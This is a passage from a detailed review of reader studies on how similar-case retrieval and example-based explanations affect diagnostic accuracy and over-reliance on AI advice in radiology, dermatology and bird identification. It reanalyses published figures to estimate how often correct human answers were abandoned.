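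Boxes scored higher than prototypes by about 1.3 percentage points per second, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers conclude that boxes may reduce under-reliance on right advice but increase over-reliance on wrong advice. If so, prototypes would be the safer choice.

The measure can't support that conclusion by itself, because it combines agreement with speed. Suppose two physicians both fully accept a wrong diagnosis. One looks at a box and decides in 20 seconds, for a score of 5% per second. The other looks at a second radiograph and decides in 25 seconds, for a score of 4% per second. The second physician appears to trust the AI less but has made the same mistake. Physicians spent about four seconds longer on prototypes and made errors about equally often when the advice was wrong, so the difference in simple trust may largely reflect how long it takes to look at another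 image.

The extra seconds physicians took to decide did not measurably help them catch mistakes in this experiment, though a slower decision could still be useful if they spent the time checking the diagnosis. Their self-reports also did not reveal the effect of the explanations, since the type they saw did not significantly change how useful they found the advice or how confident they were.

### Similar cases without a verdict

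With content-based image retrieval (CBIR), the reader sees similar cases but no AI diagnosis of the current one. Most experiments with radiologists have used CT scans of interstitial lung diseases, a large group of disorders that inflame or scar the lungs and often look alike.

Three of the studies tested versions of Similar Patient Search, a tool from Siemens Healthineers. The reader outlines an abnormal area, and the software lists the diseases whose stored images look most similar, with sample images and textbook entries. *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System* (Pogarell, Bayerl and colleagues, 2021) tested it on medical students and residents. *AI co-pilot* (Haubold, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) and *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* (Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues, 2025) tested it on residents.

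In *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system*, Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues (2022) used a prototype from another company, contextflow. The prototype groups similar scans by visual pattern instead of by confirmed diagnosis. In *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions*, Rumberger, Lim and colleagues (2025) built a search tool for MRI scans of masses in the eye and its socket. The tool opens from the radiologist's usual image viewer and ranks diseases by how similar their stored images are to the scan being read.

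| Study | Readers | Scans | Correct without search tool | Correct with it | Time per scan, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pogarell and colleagues | 3 students | 50 | 30.0% | 85.3% | not measured |
| Pogarell and colleagues | 3 residents | 50 | 60.7% | 93.3% | not measured |
| Haubold and colleagues | 5 residents | 50 | 18.4% | 33.6% | 206 and 251 seconds |
| Böttcher and colleagues | 2 residents | 14 | 35.7% | 46.4% | 166 and 145 seconds (medians) |
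| Röhrich and colleagues | 8 radiologists | 108 | 44.9% | 46.7% | 279 and 222 seconds |
| Rumberger and colleagues | 36 radiologists | 48 | 63.2% | 73.6% | 260 and 257 seconds |

Accuracy was higher with the search tool in every study, but the gain ranged from 2 to 55 percentage points. The studies differed in whether readers could consult other sources when they didn't have the tool and whether they always read without it first, which explains some of this range.

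### Could textbooks or practice explain the gains?

The gains in the study by Pogarell and colleagues were by far the largest. In the first round, readers relied on memory. Two months later, they read the same scans using a tool that provided similar images, a built-in textbook, and filters for clinical facts such as whether the patient smoked. The gain therefore reflects all of these aids combined, and a good textbook alone might have produced much of it. The researchers also chose representative scans of diseases that were in the tool's database, which gave the search a good chance of finding the right disease.

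Readers could give up to three diagnoses, and an answer counted as correct if any of them was right. This rule doesn't explain the improvement, because nearly all correct answers in both rounds contained only one diagnosis. The published scores show this because they award fewer points when a reader adds wrong alternatives.

The residents tested by Haubold and colleagues also had no other sources in the first round. The researchers say their study can't show whether the tool is better than well-written books. To check whether the order of the rounds mattered, they had three residents read the scans again a year later, first without the tool and then with it on the same day. Scores rose significantly with the tool, so the original gain was probably not just practice, although a second look on the same day may itself help. Using the tool increased reading time by 22% across all 50 scans, but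 by only 7% in the second half.

Böttcher and colleagues let residents use other sources in every session and found a smaller gain. Their abstract reports that correct readings rose from 35.7% to 53.6%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.302). But the first figure is from the first session, when residents didn't have the tool, and the second is from the last session, when using it was optional and the patients were different. The residents had already scored 53.6% the first time they saw the second set of patients, so that set may have been easier. On the set they read both without and with the tool, correct readings rose from 10 to 13 out of 28, and all of the gain came from one resident. The session without the tool was six weeks earlier, so practice could also have contributed.

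Röhrich and colleagues also let radiologists use other sources throughout. Their abstract reports that "overall" accuracy rose from 34.7% to 42.2% (p = 0.083), but the published table shows these figures cover only the readings in which the radiologist looked something up.

| | First phase, without search tool | Second phase, with search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist looked something up | 34.7% of 95 readings | 42.2% of 154 readings |
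| Radiologist looked nothing up | 52.9% of 121 readings | 58.3% of 60 readings |
| All readings | 44.9% of 216 readings | 46.7% of 214 readings |

Accuracy rose by more than five points in each group but by less than two overall, which can happen when people look things up more often. Suppose a radiologist reads ten scans. They look up the four hardest and get one right, and they get four of the other six right. With a faster tool, they also look up two scans of medium difficulty, but still get only one of those two right. Accuracy rises from 25% to 33% on the scans they look up and from 67% to 75% on the rest, although they get the same five scans right as before.

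Some of the time saved in this experiment may also be due to practice. After statistical adjustment, readings took 31.3% less time in the second phase, which came 9 to 15 months after the first. Radiologists saved 110 seconds when they looked something up, but they also saved 39 seconds when they looked nothing up and the tool can't have helped. They may have become faster, or the scans on which they looked nothing up may have been easier in the second phase.

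The eye study by Rumberger and colleagues provides the best evidence of a benefit. Half of the radiologists used the tool on their first four scans and half on their last four, so practice affected both conditions equally. Although they could use websites and other references in both conditions, their accuracy was about 10 points higher with the tool, which was just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Reading time did not change meaningfully.

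The tool also changed where radiologists looked for information. They consulted Radiopaedia, an online collection of cases, in 60% of readings without the tool and 18% with it. When the tool was available, they used it as their only reference in 71% of readings. Checking only one source is quicker, but it makes radiologists less likely to find evidence that the source's results are misleading. Accuracy was highest, at 83%, when radiologists combined the tool with other references. This doesn't prove that the other references helped, because radiologists chose when to use them.

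Böttcher and colleagues also describe an earlier lung study by Choe and colleagues, in which accuracy rose from 46.1% to 60.9%. Its test scans came from the same database that the software searched, which may have made good matches easier to find.

### How many correct diagnoses became wrong?

None of the five archive-search studies reported how often the tool led a reader from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. Röhrich et al. and Rumberger et al. couldn't have measured this directly, because no reader in their experiments saw the same scan both with and without the tool. In the other three studies, readers saw the same scans both ways, and part of the answer can be worked out from the published figures.

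Haubold and colleagues acknowledge that a similar-looking case with a different disease could lead a resident away from the correct diagnosis. They argue that this had no major impact because all five residents improved overall, but overall accuracy can rise even if similar cases mislead residents on some images.

Their table gives each resident's Cohen's kappa, a measure of how far the results of two rounds agree beyond what chance would produce:

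$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of scans with the same result in both rounds, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If "result" means whether the diagnosis was correct, kappa can be used to calculate how many scans a resident got right both times.

For example, the second resident read 10 of the 50 scans correctly without the tool and 11 with it. If 4 scans were read correctly in both rounds, 6 correct answers became wrong and 7 wrong ones became correct. The other 37 scans had the same result in both rounds, so $p_o = 0.74$. The agreement expected by chance is $p_e = 0.20\times 0.22+0.80\times 0.78=0.668$. This gives a kappa of 0.22, the published value. If 3 or 5 scans had been read correctly in both rounds, kappa would have been 0.10 or 0.34.

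| Resident | Right without tool | Right with tool | Published kappa | Right both times | Correct answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 19 | 0.07 | 3 | 3 | 16 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 0.22 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 14 | 0.12 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| 4 | 13 | 17 | 0.34 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | 10 | 23 | 0.45 | 10 | 0 | 13 |
| Total | 46 | 84 | | 28 | 18 | 56 |

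In all five cases, one whole number reproduces the published kappa to two decimal places, which would be an unlikely coincidence if the interpretation were wrong. (The first-round scores are those in the paper's text. Its table lists one fewer correct answer for three of the residents, and those scores don't fit the kappas.)

With the tool, the residents correctly diagnosed 56 cases they had originally got wrong, but got wrong 18 of the 46 (39%) they had originally got right. The second resident lost 6 of 10 correct diagnoses this way, yet the paper lists this resident as doing no worse with the tool.

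The tool may not have caused all 18 losses. At least three months passed between the rounds, the scans were very hard for these residents, and some of the first answers were probably lucky guesses, so residents who read the scans twice without any tool would also have changed some correct answers. Measuring how many would require a control group. Even so, the claim that residents were rarely drawn away from a correct diagnosis is not well supported.

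The losses were smaller in the study by Pogarell and colleagues. Without the tool, the three residents were right on 91 readings in total. With it, they were wrong on only 10, so at most 10 of the 91 correct diagnoses (11%) became wrong. The scans they read were representative examples of diseases in the database, and they knew the patient's main symptoms, while the residents in the study by Haubold and colleagues knew only age and sex. Similar cases may do less damage when the results usually include the right disease and the reader has other information to help recognise it.

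One resident in the study by Böttcher and colleagues improved. The published p-value of 0.375 is consistent with this resident correcting four wrong diagnoses and changing one of five initially correct diagnoses to a wrong one. The other resident got five diagnoses right both times, but these may not have been the same five.

In Rumberger and colleagues' scan-by-scan comparison, accuracy rose on 21 scans when the tool was available, stayed the same on 18 and fell on 9. On three of those nine, it fell from two correct readings out of three to none. Some drops of this size are likely by chance with so few readings per scan. If every reader had an even chance of being right, about 5% of scans, or two or three of the 48, would go from two correct readings to none. The researchers say they did not evaluate whether confusing or irrelevant results misled radiologists, and that a radiologist might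 mistake a retrieved case for strong diagnostic evidence.

### When the search repeats the reader's own mistake

An archive search can also reinforce an error the reader has already made. With the lung tools, the reader chooses which part of the scan to find matches for. A resident who outlines a harmless area, or only one of two important patterns, will get images that resemble the outlined area. These results may support the impression that led the resident to outline it.

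Readers differ a lot in how they search. In the study by Böttcher and colleagues, one resident drew an average of 2.3 outlines per patient, the other drew 1.1, and an expert always drew one. In about three-quarters of the residents' searches, the top result shared at least one visual pattern with the outlined area. This is a lenient test, because many lung diseases share the same patterns, so a matching result can still show the wrong disease.

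Radiologists may also disagree about whether a retrieved scan is a good match. In *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval*, one radiologist rated 53% of the retrieved chest scans as similar to the original, while another rated 76% as similar. The second radiologist would have seen more apparent support for a diagnosis in the same search results.

Agreement between readers does not prove that their diagnoses are right. *Mind the gap* (Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues, 2026), a review of image retrieval in radiology, cites a 2025 study of nine readers in which similar scans improved both accuracy and agreement in classifying a pattern of lung scarring. But if readers all see the same misleading cases, they may agree on the same wrong answer, and a second reader is then less likely to catch the error.

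### Archive search in hospitals today

Hospitals seem to rarely use tools that find similar cases. Spada and colleagues cite a survey in which 48% of European radiologists reported using AI, but mostly to detect or classify findings and write reports. They say that no commercial system for searching by image content exists in clinical radiology, but Pogarell and colleagues and Böttcher and colleagues both describe the tool they tested, Similar Patient Search, as commercially available.

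A useful archive of similar cases needs confirmed diagnoses, which are expensive to collect. Without them, even a close visual match can mislead a radiologist. Which cases count as similar also depends on the task. A radiologist identifying a tumour needs cases with the same shape and tissue type, while one monitoring treatment needs patients whose tumours changed in a similar way. Most current systems can't find those patients because they compare only single examinations.

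According to Spada and colleagues, US and EU rules mainly address tools that give a yes-or-no output, so it is unclear how they apply to software that returns a ranked list of past cases. Such a list can still influence a diagnosis, so regulators would need to know how often it leads radiologists to a wrong one. Spada and colleagues propose prospective studies at several hospitals to measure the effect on diagnosis and workflow. These studies could also use a judge-advisor design to count the correct diagnoses that radiologists abandon after seeing similar cases.

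## How do similar images affect the diagnosis of skin lesions?

Similar images did not measurably improve diagnosis in the largest dermatology experiment to test them. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) recruited 302 people from 41 countries, including 169 board-certified dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 general practitioners. Participants diagnosed dermoscopic images (magnified photographs of the skin), choosing among seven diagnoses such as melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer) and nevus (an ordinary mole). Each batch of 28 images contained four of each diagnosis.

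Participants diagnosed each image first unaided and then with one of four kinds of support. Three presented the same neural network's output in different forms. The fourth showed how often 511 earlier human raters had chosen each diagnosis.

| Support | What participants saw | Effect on accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | The network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
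| Malignancy score | The network's probability that the lesion was malignant | No improvement | 5.2 seconds |
| Similar images | The four closest archive images for each of the seven diagnoses | No improvement | 16.5 seconds |
| Crowd probabilities | The share of earlier raters who chose each diagnosis | Improved | 4.5 seconds |

When shown the network's probabilities, participants did about as well as the network itself, which averaged 77.7% across the seven diagnoses. They used both the ranking of the diagnoses and the gaps between their probabilities. When their own diagnosis differed from the network's top one, they mostly kept it only if the network ranked it second or third, and they switched more readily when the top probability was much higher than the rest.

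The similar images came with no such ranking. The software showed four images for every diagnosis, so the mixture of labels was the same for every lesion, and participants had to work out which group looked most like the lesion they were diagnosing. Tschandl and colleagues acknowledge that a different display might therefore have helped more.

The images also replaced the network's prediction, so the experiment separates the effect of similar images from that of a displayed prediction. It can't show whether adding images to a prediction makes people accept more wrong predictions, and the lack of a net improvement doesn't prove that the images were harmless.

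### The faulty AI showed only probabilities

The paper's abstract reports that faulty AI can mislead clinicians of all levels, including experts. The paper also tested similar images, but not in the experiment with faulty AI, so this finding is not evidence that misleading images fool dermatologists.

Tschandl and colleagues tested faulty support separately with 155 participants, who saw only the network's class probabilities. For some images, they changed the probabilities so that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis ranked highest. The median participant's accuracy rose by 9.5% with the unaltered probabilities and fell by 6.3% with the altered ones. Every experience group did worse with the faulty support than without it, although the most experienced group had only 14 people.

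This is good evidence of over-reliance on wrong probabilities. It may understate the problem, since a random wrong diagnosis is often less plausible than the network's own mistakes. Misleading similar images might do more or less harm than wrong probabilities. Cases that people remember can distort their judgments of new ones, so displayed cases might too. But a display with four images of every diagnosis always includes the correct diagnosis, which gives the reader a chance to notice it.

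### When people stop looking at the examples

Participants could enlarge the small similar images, but they enlarged few from the start and fewer as the experiment went on. Tschandl and colleagues conclude that people tended to ignore this kind of support over time, although the count misses anyone who compared the images without enlarging them. People may have lost interest because similar images take longer to use. At the average speeds, a batch of 28 lesions takes about eight minutes with similar images and two with probabilities. The platform was also designed mainly for phones and tablets, where 28 pictures are hard to compare.

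*Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2021) also found that, over the course of a survey, both experts and non-experts became less confident that examples and counter-examples of skin lesions helped them classify lesions.

Similar images can mislead dermatologists or help them notice a wrong prediction only if the dermatologists look at them. Those who skip the images are as likely to over-rely on the prediction as if it had been shown alone. A study that finds no effect of examples on over-reliance therefore needs to report whether people looked at them. Otherwise, its readers could wrongly conclude that the examples are harmless, when they would mislead people who looked at them, or useless, when they would help those people catch mistakes.

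Short experiments may also exaggerate both the benefits and the harms of examples. A volunteer who diagnoses 20 lesions in a laboratory has more reason to study each picture than a dermatologist near the end of a busy clinic, who has less time to check explanations.

### When the labels act as a vote

In two smaller experiments, similar images did improve accuracy. Both used the most similar images in the archive, whatever their diagnosis, so the labels showed which diagnosis the search favoured.

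*How Users Perceive Content-Based Image Retrieval for Identifying Skin Images* (Sadeghi, Chilana and Atkins, 2018) tested 16 graduate students with no expertise in skin disease. After a ten-minute tutorial, each student sorted 20 lesions into four categories without help and 20 while seeing the 15 most similar images from a collection. The software didn't show a prediction.

| Diagnosis | Correct without similar images | Correct with similar images |
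|---|---|---|
| Nevus | 50 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Melanoma | 37 of 80 | 49 of 80 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 49 of 80 | 57 of 80 |
| Seborrheic keratosis | 29 of 80 | 19 of 80 |

Students' overall accuracy rose from 51.6% without similar images to 60.9% with them, a statistically significant difference. (The counts with similar images add up to 197, two more than the published total.) But students did worse on seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth that can look like melanoma, and their accuracy with similar images was about the level of chance. Sadeghi and colleagues suggest that the collection contained few images of this condition, so the search mostly returned images of other conditions.

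The drop for seborrheic keratosis was not statistically significant, and the similar images may not have caused it. The researchers chose one set of lesions to show with similar images and another to show without them, and only four lesions were in both sets. The seborrheic keratoses may therefore have been harder in the set with similar images. The overall gain could also partly reflect differences between the sets. Students switched halfway through, and whether they started with or without the images was random, which controls for practice and tiredness but not for differences between the lesions.

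*Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* (Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues, 2023) tested one experienced dermatologist and eight residents at a hospital in Zurich. Each diagnosed 100 dermoscopic images. After a one-day break, they diagnosed the same images again, this time seeing the six most similar images to each one and their true labels. The researchers adapted Silva and colleagues' method, which uses heatmaps to focus the search for similar images, but did not show the doctors the heatmaps.

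Readers' average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%. They corrected 224 of their 340 wrong diagnoses and abandoned 20 of their 560 correct ones. They also missed fewer melanomas (14 of 64, down from 21) and mistook fewer other lesions for melanoma (81, down from 171). Gassner and colleagues see the small number of abandoned diagnoses as an important sign that the software does not lead readers into confident mistakes.

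That is too reassuring, because the most common label among the six similar images was correct for about 89% of lesions. It was wrong in just under 100 of the readers' 900 readings, and in 12 of these they abandoned a correct diagnosis for that wrong label. That is about 12% of their correct diagnoses if they had initially been right in all of these readings, or about 20% if they had been right at their usual rate of 62%. In the rest of the readings, they abandoned fewer than 2% of their correct diagnoses.

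Some of these changes would probably have happened without similar images, since readers were seeing difficult lesions a second time. Still, a misleading majority seems to be a real risk, though it is hard to see in the total of 20 because such majorities were rare. They may be more common in practice, because almost 80% of the test images were moles. For moles, 95% of the six retrieved images were also moles, but for melanomas only 69% were also melanomas.

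This abundance of moles may also help explain why similar images did so much better here than in the experiment by Tschandl and colleagues, where one lesion in seven was a mole. The display is another likely explanation. On average, readers in Zurich would have done better by copying the most common label every time, and only the two who were best without help beat that strategy. Much of the readers' improvement could therefore have come from the labels, with the pictures adding little.

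A comparison group that saw only the most common label would have tested this, but neither experiment had one.

### Pictures beside a list of suggested conditions

Software for primary care more often names possible conditions and illustrates them. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (Krakowski, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review of 12 studies published up to 2022, found only two that used image retrieval to explain the AI's output. One was the experiment by Tschandl and colleagues. The other, by Jain and colleagues (2021), tested a tool that displayed similar images, up to five suggested conditions and the AI's confidence in those conditions.

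Jain and colleagues recruited 20 primary care physicians and 20 nurse practitioners, and used 1,048 past cases covering 120 skin conditions. The clinicians saw ordinary photographs and information about the patient. For each case, one group had the tool and the other didn't, and the groups swapped roles between cases. This design is a sound test of whether the tool as a whole helps clinicians, and Jain and colleagues concluded that it could help. But the tool always showed the suggestions, confidence levels and images together, so the study can't separate the effect of the images from that of the prediction.

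A recent study with the public has the same limitation. *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions* (Sayres and Liu, 2026) describes a trial in which 2,345 people in the US each looked at past cases and imagined that the skin problem was their own. One group used ordinary tools such as web searches. A second saw three to seven conditions suggested by an AI, with textbook images and descriptions. A third used the same interface, but with conditions chosen by dermatologists. The first two columns below show the exact figures from ReachMD's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* (2026), and the third is calculated from them.

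| Group | Named a condition | Named a correct one | Named a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools | 41.2% | 7.9% | 33.4% |
| AI's suggestions with images | 62.3% | 22.8% | 39.5% |
| Dermatologists' suggestions with images | 61.8% | 36.2% | 25.6% |

The AI nearly tripled the share of cases in which people named a correct condition, but it also raised the share in which they named a wrong one. Many people who would otherwise have had no answer apparently picked one from the list. People who used the AI were also slightly more likely than the control group to choose a less urgent next step than a dermatologist would (30% compared with 27%).

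The last two groups used the same interface, so the difference between them shows how much the quality of the suggestions matters. Even with a list from dermatologists, people chose a wrong condition in about a quarter of cases. The trial can't show whether the pictures led to these errors, because no group saw the list without pictures.

Pictures probably do influence such choices. Sayres and Liu also describe a study in which 110 people with skin problems used a similar app before seeing a clinician, and relied heavily on matching the textbook images to their own skin. In contrast, participants in the experiment by Tschandl and colleagues gradually stopped enlarging images. The app users had only one problem to look up, and those who couldn't interpret a condition's name may have had little other information to use.

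### Recent studies test other explanations

No reader study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested retrieved skin images with clinicians. Recent work has tested other kinds of explanation. For example, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) used eye tracking to study how 76 dermatologists distinguished melanomas from moles. The dermatologists diagnosed 16 images with the AI's predictions alone, then the same images with an added explanation that described the suspicious features in words and marked their locations.

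Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on melanomas and on moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Results improved for 34 dermatologists and got worse for 20. Unlike the retrieval studies, this one compared predictions with and without an explanation, but part of the gain may come from seeing the images a second time. We also can't tell from an overall gain whether dermatologists rejected more of the AI's mistakes. The eye tracking showed they looked at more points on the screen when they disagreed with the AI, which suggests that disagreement made them work harder. The same method could show whether dermatologists look at similar images, and whether those who do are better at catching mistakes.

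New retrieval studies would be worthwhile because the networks have improved, and a better network should also find more relevant images. In a comparison on 1,117 skin lesions reported by HMP Global Learning Network (2026), an early type of neural network was right 56.7% of the time, a modern one 72.2%, and expert dermatologists 74.2%.

### Do similar images work across skin tones?

None of the retrieval experiments breaks down its results by skin tone, so we can't tell from them whether the effect of similar images differs between lighter and darker skin. Dermatologists often classify skin on a scale from type I, very pale skin that always burns, to type VI, the darkest. In the test collection used by Tschandl and colleagues, 79% of the images came from Vienna and Queensland. The patients in Vienna mostly had skin types I to III, and those in Queensland types I or II. The rest of the images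 came from Turkey, New Zealand, Sweden and Argentina.

*Race- and Ethnicity-Stratified Analysis of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool* separately examines the tool tested by Jain and colleagues. Race and ethnicity are only a rough guide to skin tone, however, and the underlying experiment tested the suggestions and images together.

Skin tone could matter more when a tool shows similar images than when it shows only a prediction, because the reader has to judge the resemblance. The same rash can look red on pale skin and brown or purple on dark skin, so the reader may mistake a correct match for a wrong one, or the reverse. Sayres and Liu conclude from the study of 110 app users that such tools need images covering a range of skin tones. An archive with few images of dark skin may also return the wrong diseases for patients with dark skin. The collection used by Sadeghi and colleagues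 may likewise have returned the wrong diseases for seborrheic keratosis.

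## What happens when the retrieved examples are themselves misleading?

A retrieved case can mislead a reviewer even when its label is correct and the match is close. For example, two confirmed cancers can support a wrong diagnosis of cancer. Retrieved cases can also lead a radiologist to reject a correct diagnosis, as when the model identifies a cancer but the search returns two scars. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) name four combinations of advice and explanation in *Fool Me Once?*, and the names also fit when the explanation is a retrieved example.

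| | Examples support the prediction | Examples contradict the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction right | Convincing: the reviewer has a reason to accept it | Confusing: the reviewer may reject a right answer |
| Prediction wrong | Misleading: the reviewer may accept a wrong answer | Revealing: the reviewer has a chance to catch the mistake |

Misleading examples are most dangerous when the model's output is also wrong, because they seem to confirm the mistake. This may also be common, since the examples closest to a case tend to share the model's errors.

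### Pictures that agree or disagree with the model

*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested all four combinations with 136 people recruited through birding and conservation groups and an online survey platform. Each person named the species of bird in 12 photographs, first alone and then with the model's prediction and an explanation. For 67 participants, the explanation was the three most similar training photographs, without species names. The other 69 saw a sentence describing the bird. The model was wrong on half of the 12 photographs, although it was right on 86% of the larger set from which the researchers chose them.

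The researchers used a short identification test to divide participants into 83 experts, who scored 84% on average, and 53 non-experts, who scored 39%. Of those who saw similar photographs, 42 were experts and 25 were non-experts.

Morrison and colleagues called an example-based explanation "correct" if all three photographs showed the species the model predicted, and "incorrect" if at least two did not. The terms describe whether the examples agree with the prediction, regardless of whether the prediction is true. In one case, the model mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, and all three similar photographs were of Tennessee warblers. This explanation is "incorrect" by their definition, although the photographs showed the right answer. "Agreeing" and "disagreeing" would be clearer terms.

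Each participant saw three photographs for each of the four combinations. The table gives the results for the people who saw similar photographs.

| Prediction | What the researchers measured | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct first answers kept (RSR) | 29% with agreeing examples, 57% with disagreeing ones | No significant difference |
| Right | Wrong first answers corrected (RAIR) | 16 points higher with agreeing examples (p = 0.10) | 26 points higher with agreeing examples (p = 0.01) |

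Experts abandoned about seven in ten of their correct answers when a wrong prediction came with three photographs of the predicted species, compared with about four in ten when the photographs did not match the prediction. Experts could recognise the birds without labels, and in 60% of the cases where the photographs did not match the wrong prediction, all three showed the same alternative species.

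Non-experts' final accuracy was 49% when they saw agreeing photographs and 37% when they saw disagreeing ones. They would have scored 50% in both cases by always following the model, so those who saw disagreeing photographs seem mainly to have rejected correct predictions.

Agreeing examples may still mislead non-experts. The published accuracy figures imply that these 25 people were right in only 25 of their 300 decisions before they saw the model's prediction. The prediction was wrong in half of the 300, so they may have had only a dozen or so correct answers to abandon, too few to detect a difference.

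The result for experts is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers didn't assign agreeing and disagreeing examples at random. They selected ten photographs for each combination, and whether the neighbours agreed with the model depended on the photograph. A bird whose nearest neighbours all belong to the wrong species may look more like that species, so experts might have given up their correct answers more often even without seeing examples. Birders also normally use location and habitat, which the photographs lacked, so the experts may have been less sure than usual.

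The study also had no prediction-only arm, so we can't tell whether agreeing examples made experts worse at resisting wrong advice, disagreeing examples made them better at it, or both.

Later descriptions of this study seem to conflict because its two main findings are opposite effects. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports only that incorrect explanations lowered accuracy, particularly for non-experts. Casolin and colleagues write in one place that disagreeing examples were particularly deceptive, which is defensible for right predictions. In another, they write that agreeing examples of wrong advice misled experts, which is defensible for wrong predictions. The original paper also says that participants overrode wrong advice more often when the explanations were "correct", but the regression coefficient reported just before that sentence (−1.40) and the rates of 29% and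 57% show the reverse.

The paper's summary measure, "deception of reliance", also obscures the direction of the effect. It is the distance between people's results with agreeing examples (A) and with disagreeing ones (D):

$$\text{DoR}=\sqrt{(\text{RAIR}_A-\text{RAIR}_D)^2+(\text{RSR}_A-\text{RSR}_D)^2}$$

For experts, the two differences are 0.16 and −0.28, which gives a score of 0.32. Because squaring removes the signs, the score rises both when disagreeing examples help experts catch mistakes and when they lead people to reject correct predictions. "Deception" is therefore a poor name for the score, which is better read as a measure of how strongly people respond to whether the examples agree with the model.

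Experts who read a description had a score of only 0.11. But an incorrect description contained a factual error, such as the wrong colour for a bird's head, which is quite different from a picture of another species. Morrison and colleagues advise against comparing the two types of explanation directly.

### When people can see the model's past errors

Labels can reveal a disagreement to people who wouldn't recognise it in a picture. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on incomes and professions, participants saw two neighbours, each with its true label and the model's prediction. The counts below, based on a table in the paper, group participants' decisions by how many neighbours the model had got wrong. They combine both tasks and cover only decisions in which the model's advice was wrong.

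| Model's record on the two neighbours | Decisions | Correct before seeing the AI's advice | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on both | 33 | 13 | 9 |
| Right on one | 22 | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong on both | 23 | 15 | 20 |

Chen and colleagues detected no overall harm from examples when the model was wrong, but accuracy rose in some decisions and fell in others. When participants could see that the model had been wrong on both neighbours, their correct answers rose from 15 to 20. In the other 55 decisions, correct answers fell from 23 to 14, a final accuracy of 25%, close to the 21% that participants achieved with feature-based explanations of wrong predictions. Seeing the model's past errors seems to have protected participants.

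Part of the contrast may be due to easier cases. Participants working alone were right in 65% of the decisions in which the model had been wrong on both neighbours, and in 39% of those in which it had been right on both. But the pattern persists if we separate the decisions by first answer:

- **First answer right:** participants kept it in 13 of 15 decisions with two visible errors and 11 of 23 with fewer.
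- **First answer wrong:** they corrected it in 7 of 8 decisions with two visible errors and 3 of 32 with fewer.

The participants' comments fit this pattern. After seeing two errors, most were eager to discredit the prediction. After seeing only one, they compared the cases more carefully, which sometimes helped. One participant rejected "teacher" because the biography mentioned sophisticated art venues, and so did the biographies of two similar people, both professors.

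A visible error can also make people less likely to accept a right prediction. Participants whose first answer was wrong switched to the model's right answer in 21 of 27 decisions when it had been right on both neighbours, but in only 5 of 15 when it had been wrong on one. One visible error was a poor reason for doubt in this experiment, because the model was wrong in 22 of the 59 decisions with one such error (37%), almost exactly its overall error rate. Two visible errors were a much better reason, since the model's prediction was wrong every time they appeared.

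These counts are small, and the 78 decisions with wrong advice are not independent, because 26 people made three each and several people may have judged the same case. The number of visible errors also depended on the case, so other differences between the cases could explain some of the pattern. Even if the effect is real, it protects people only when the search finds two of the model's past mistakes, which it did in fewer than a third of the wrong-advice decisions.

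### Do people notice a poor match?

If every example agrees with the prediction, a reviewer's only warning is that the examples don't closely resemble the new case. In *Cases are King*, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson examined whether this resemblance affects how convincing people find an explanation. They analysed data from 89 people who entered details about 12 pub visitors, such as how much each had drunk and eaten. A system then predicted whether each visitor was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, and justified its prediction with the most similar past case. About half of the predictions were wrong, and the researchers didn't tell participants which.

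Participants rated each explanation on a five-point scale. How similar the past case was and whether the prediction was wrong both significantly affected how convincing they found the explanation and how much they would trust the system in future. The researchers think poor matches and wrong predictions lowered the ratings, but they leave this for further study. If they are right, participants sensed some of the mistakes without any feedback. But participants did not rate any way of presenting the cases negatively overall, even though the system was about as accurate as a coin toss.

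Some explanations also included the most similar case with the opposite outcome. Participants found these less convincing than the nearest case alone, by about 0.3 points after adjusting for similarity and wrong predictions. Being less convinced is sensible when half of the predictions are wrong, though Gates and colleagues treat it as a drawback. They don't report whether the ratings fell more for wrong predictions than for right ones. Participants also never had to accept or reject a prediction, so the study can't show whether their doubts would have prevented over-reliance. Everyone saw the same 12 visitors, so the apparent effect of similarity could partly reflect other differences between those few cases.

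### Understanding the model without catching its mistakes

An explanation can make the model's answer clearer without helping people judge whether that answer is right. In the second part of their bird experiment, Casolin and colleagues hid the model's suggestion and asked participants to guess it for four new photographs. They called an explanation high-quality if both neighbours belonged to the species the model had suggested, and low-quality if only one did.

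When the model was wrong and the explanation was high-quality, people who saw examples guessed the model's suggestion 34 percentage points more often than people who saw only shading. When the model was right but the explanation was low-quality, people who saw examples guessed it 29 points less often. The margins of error are wide (21 and 24 points), and each combination of right or wrong suggestion and high- or low-quality explanation was tested with only one photograph.

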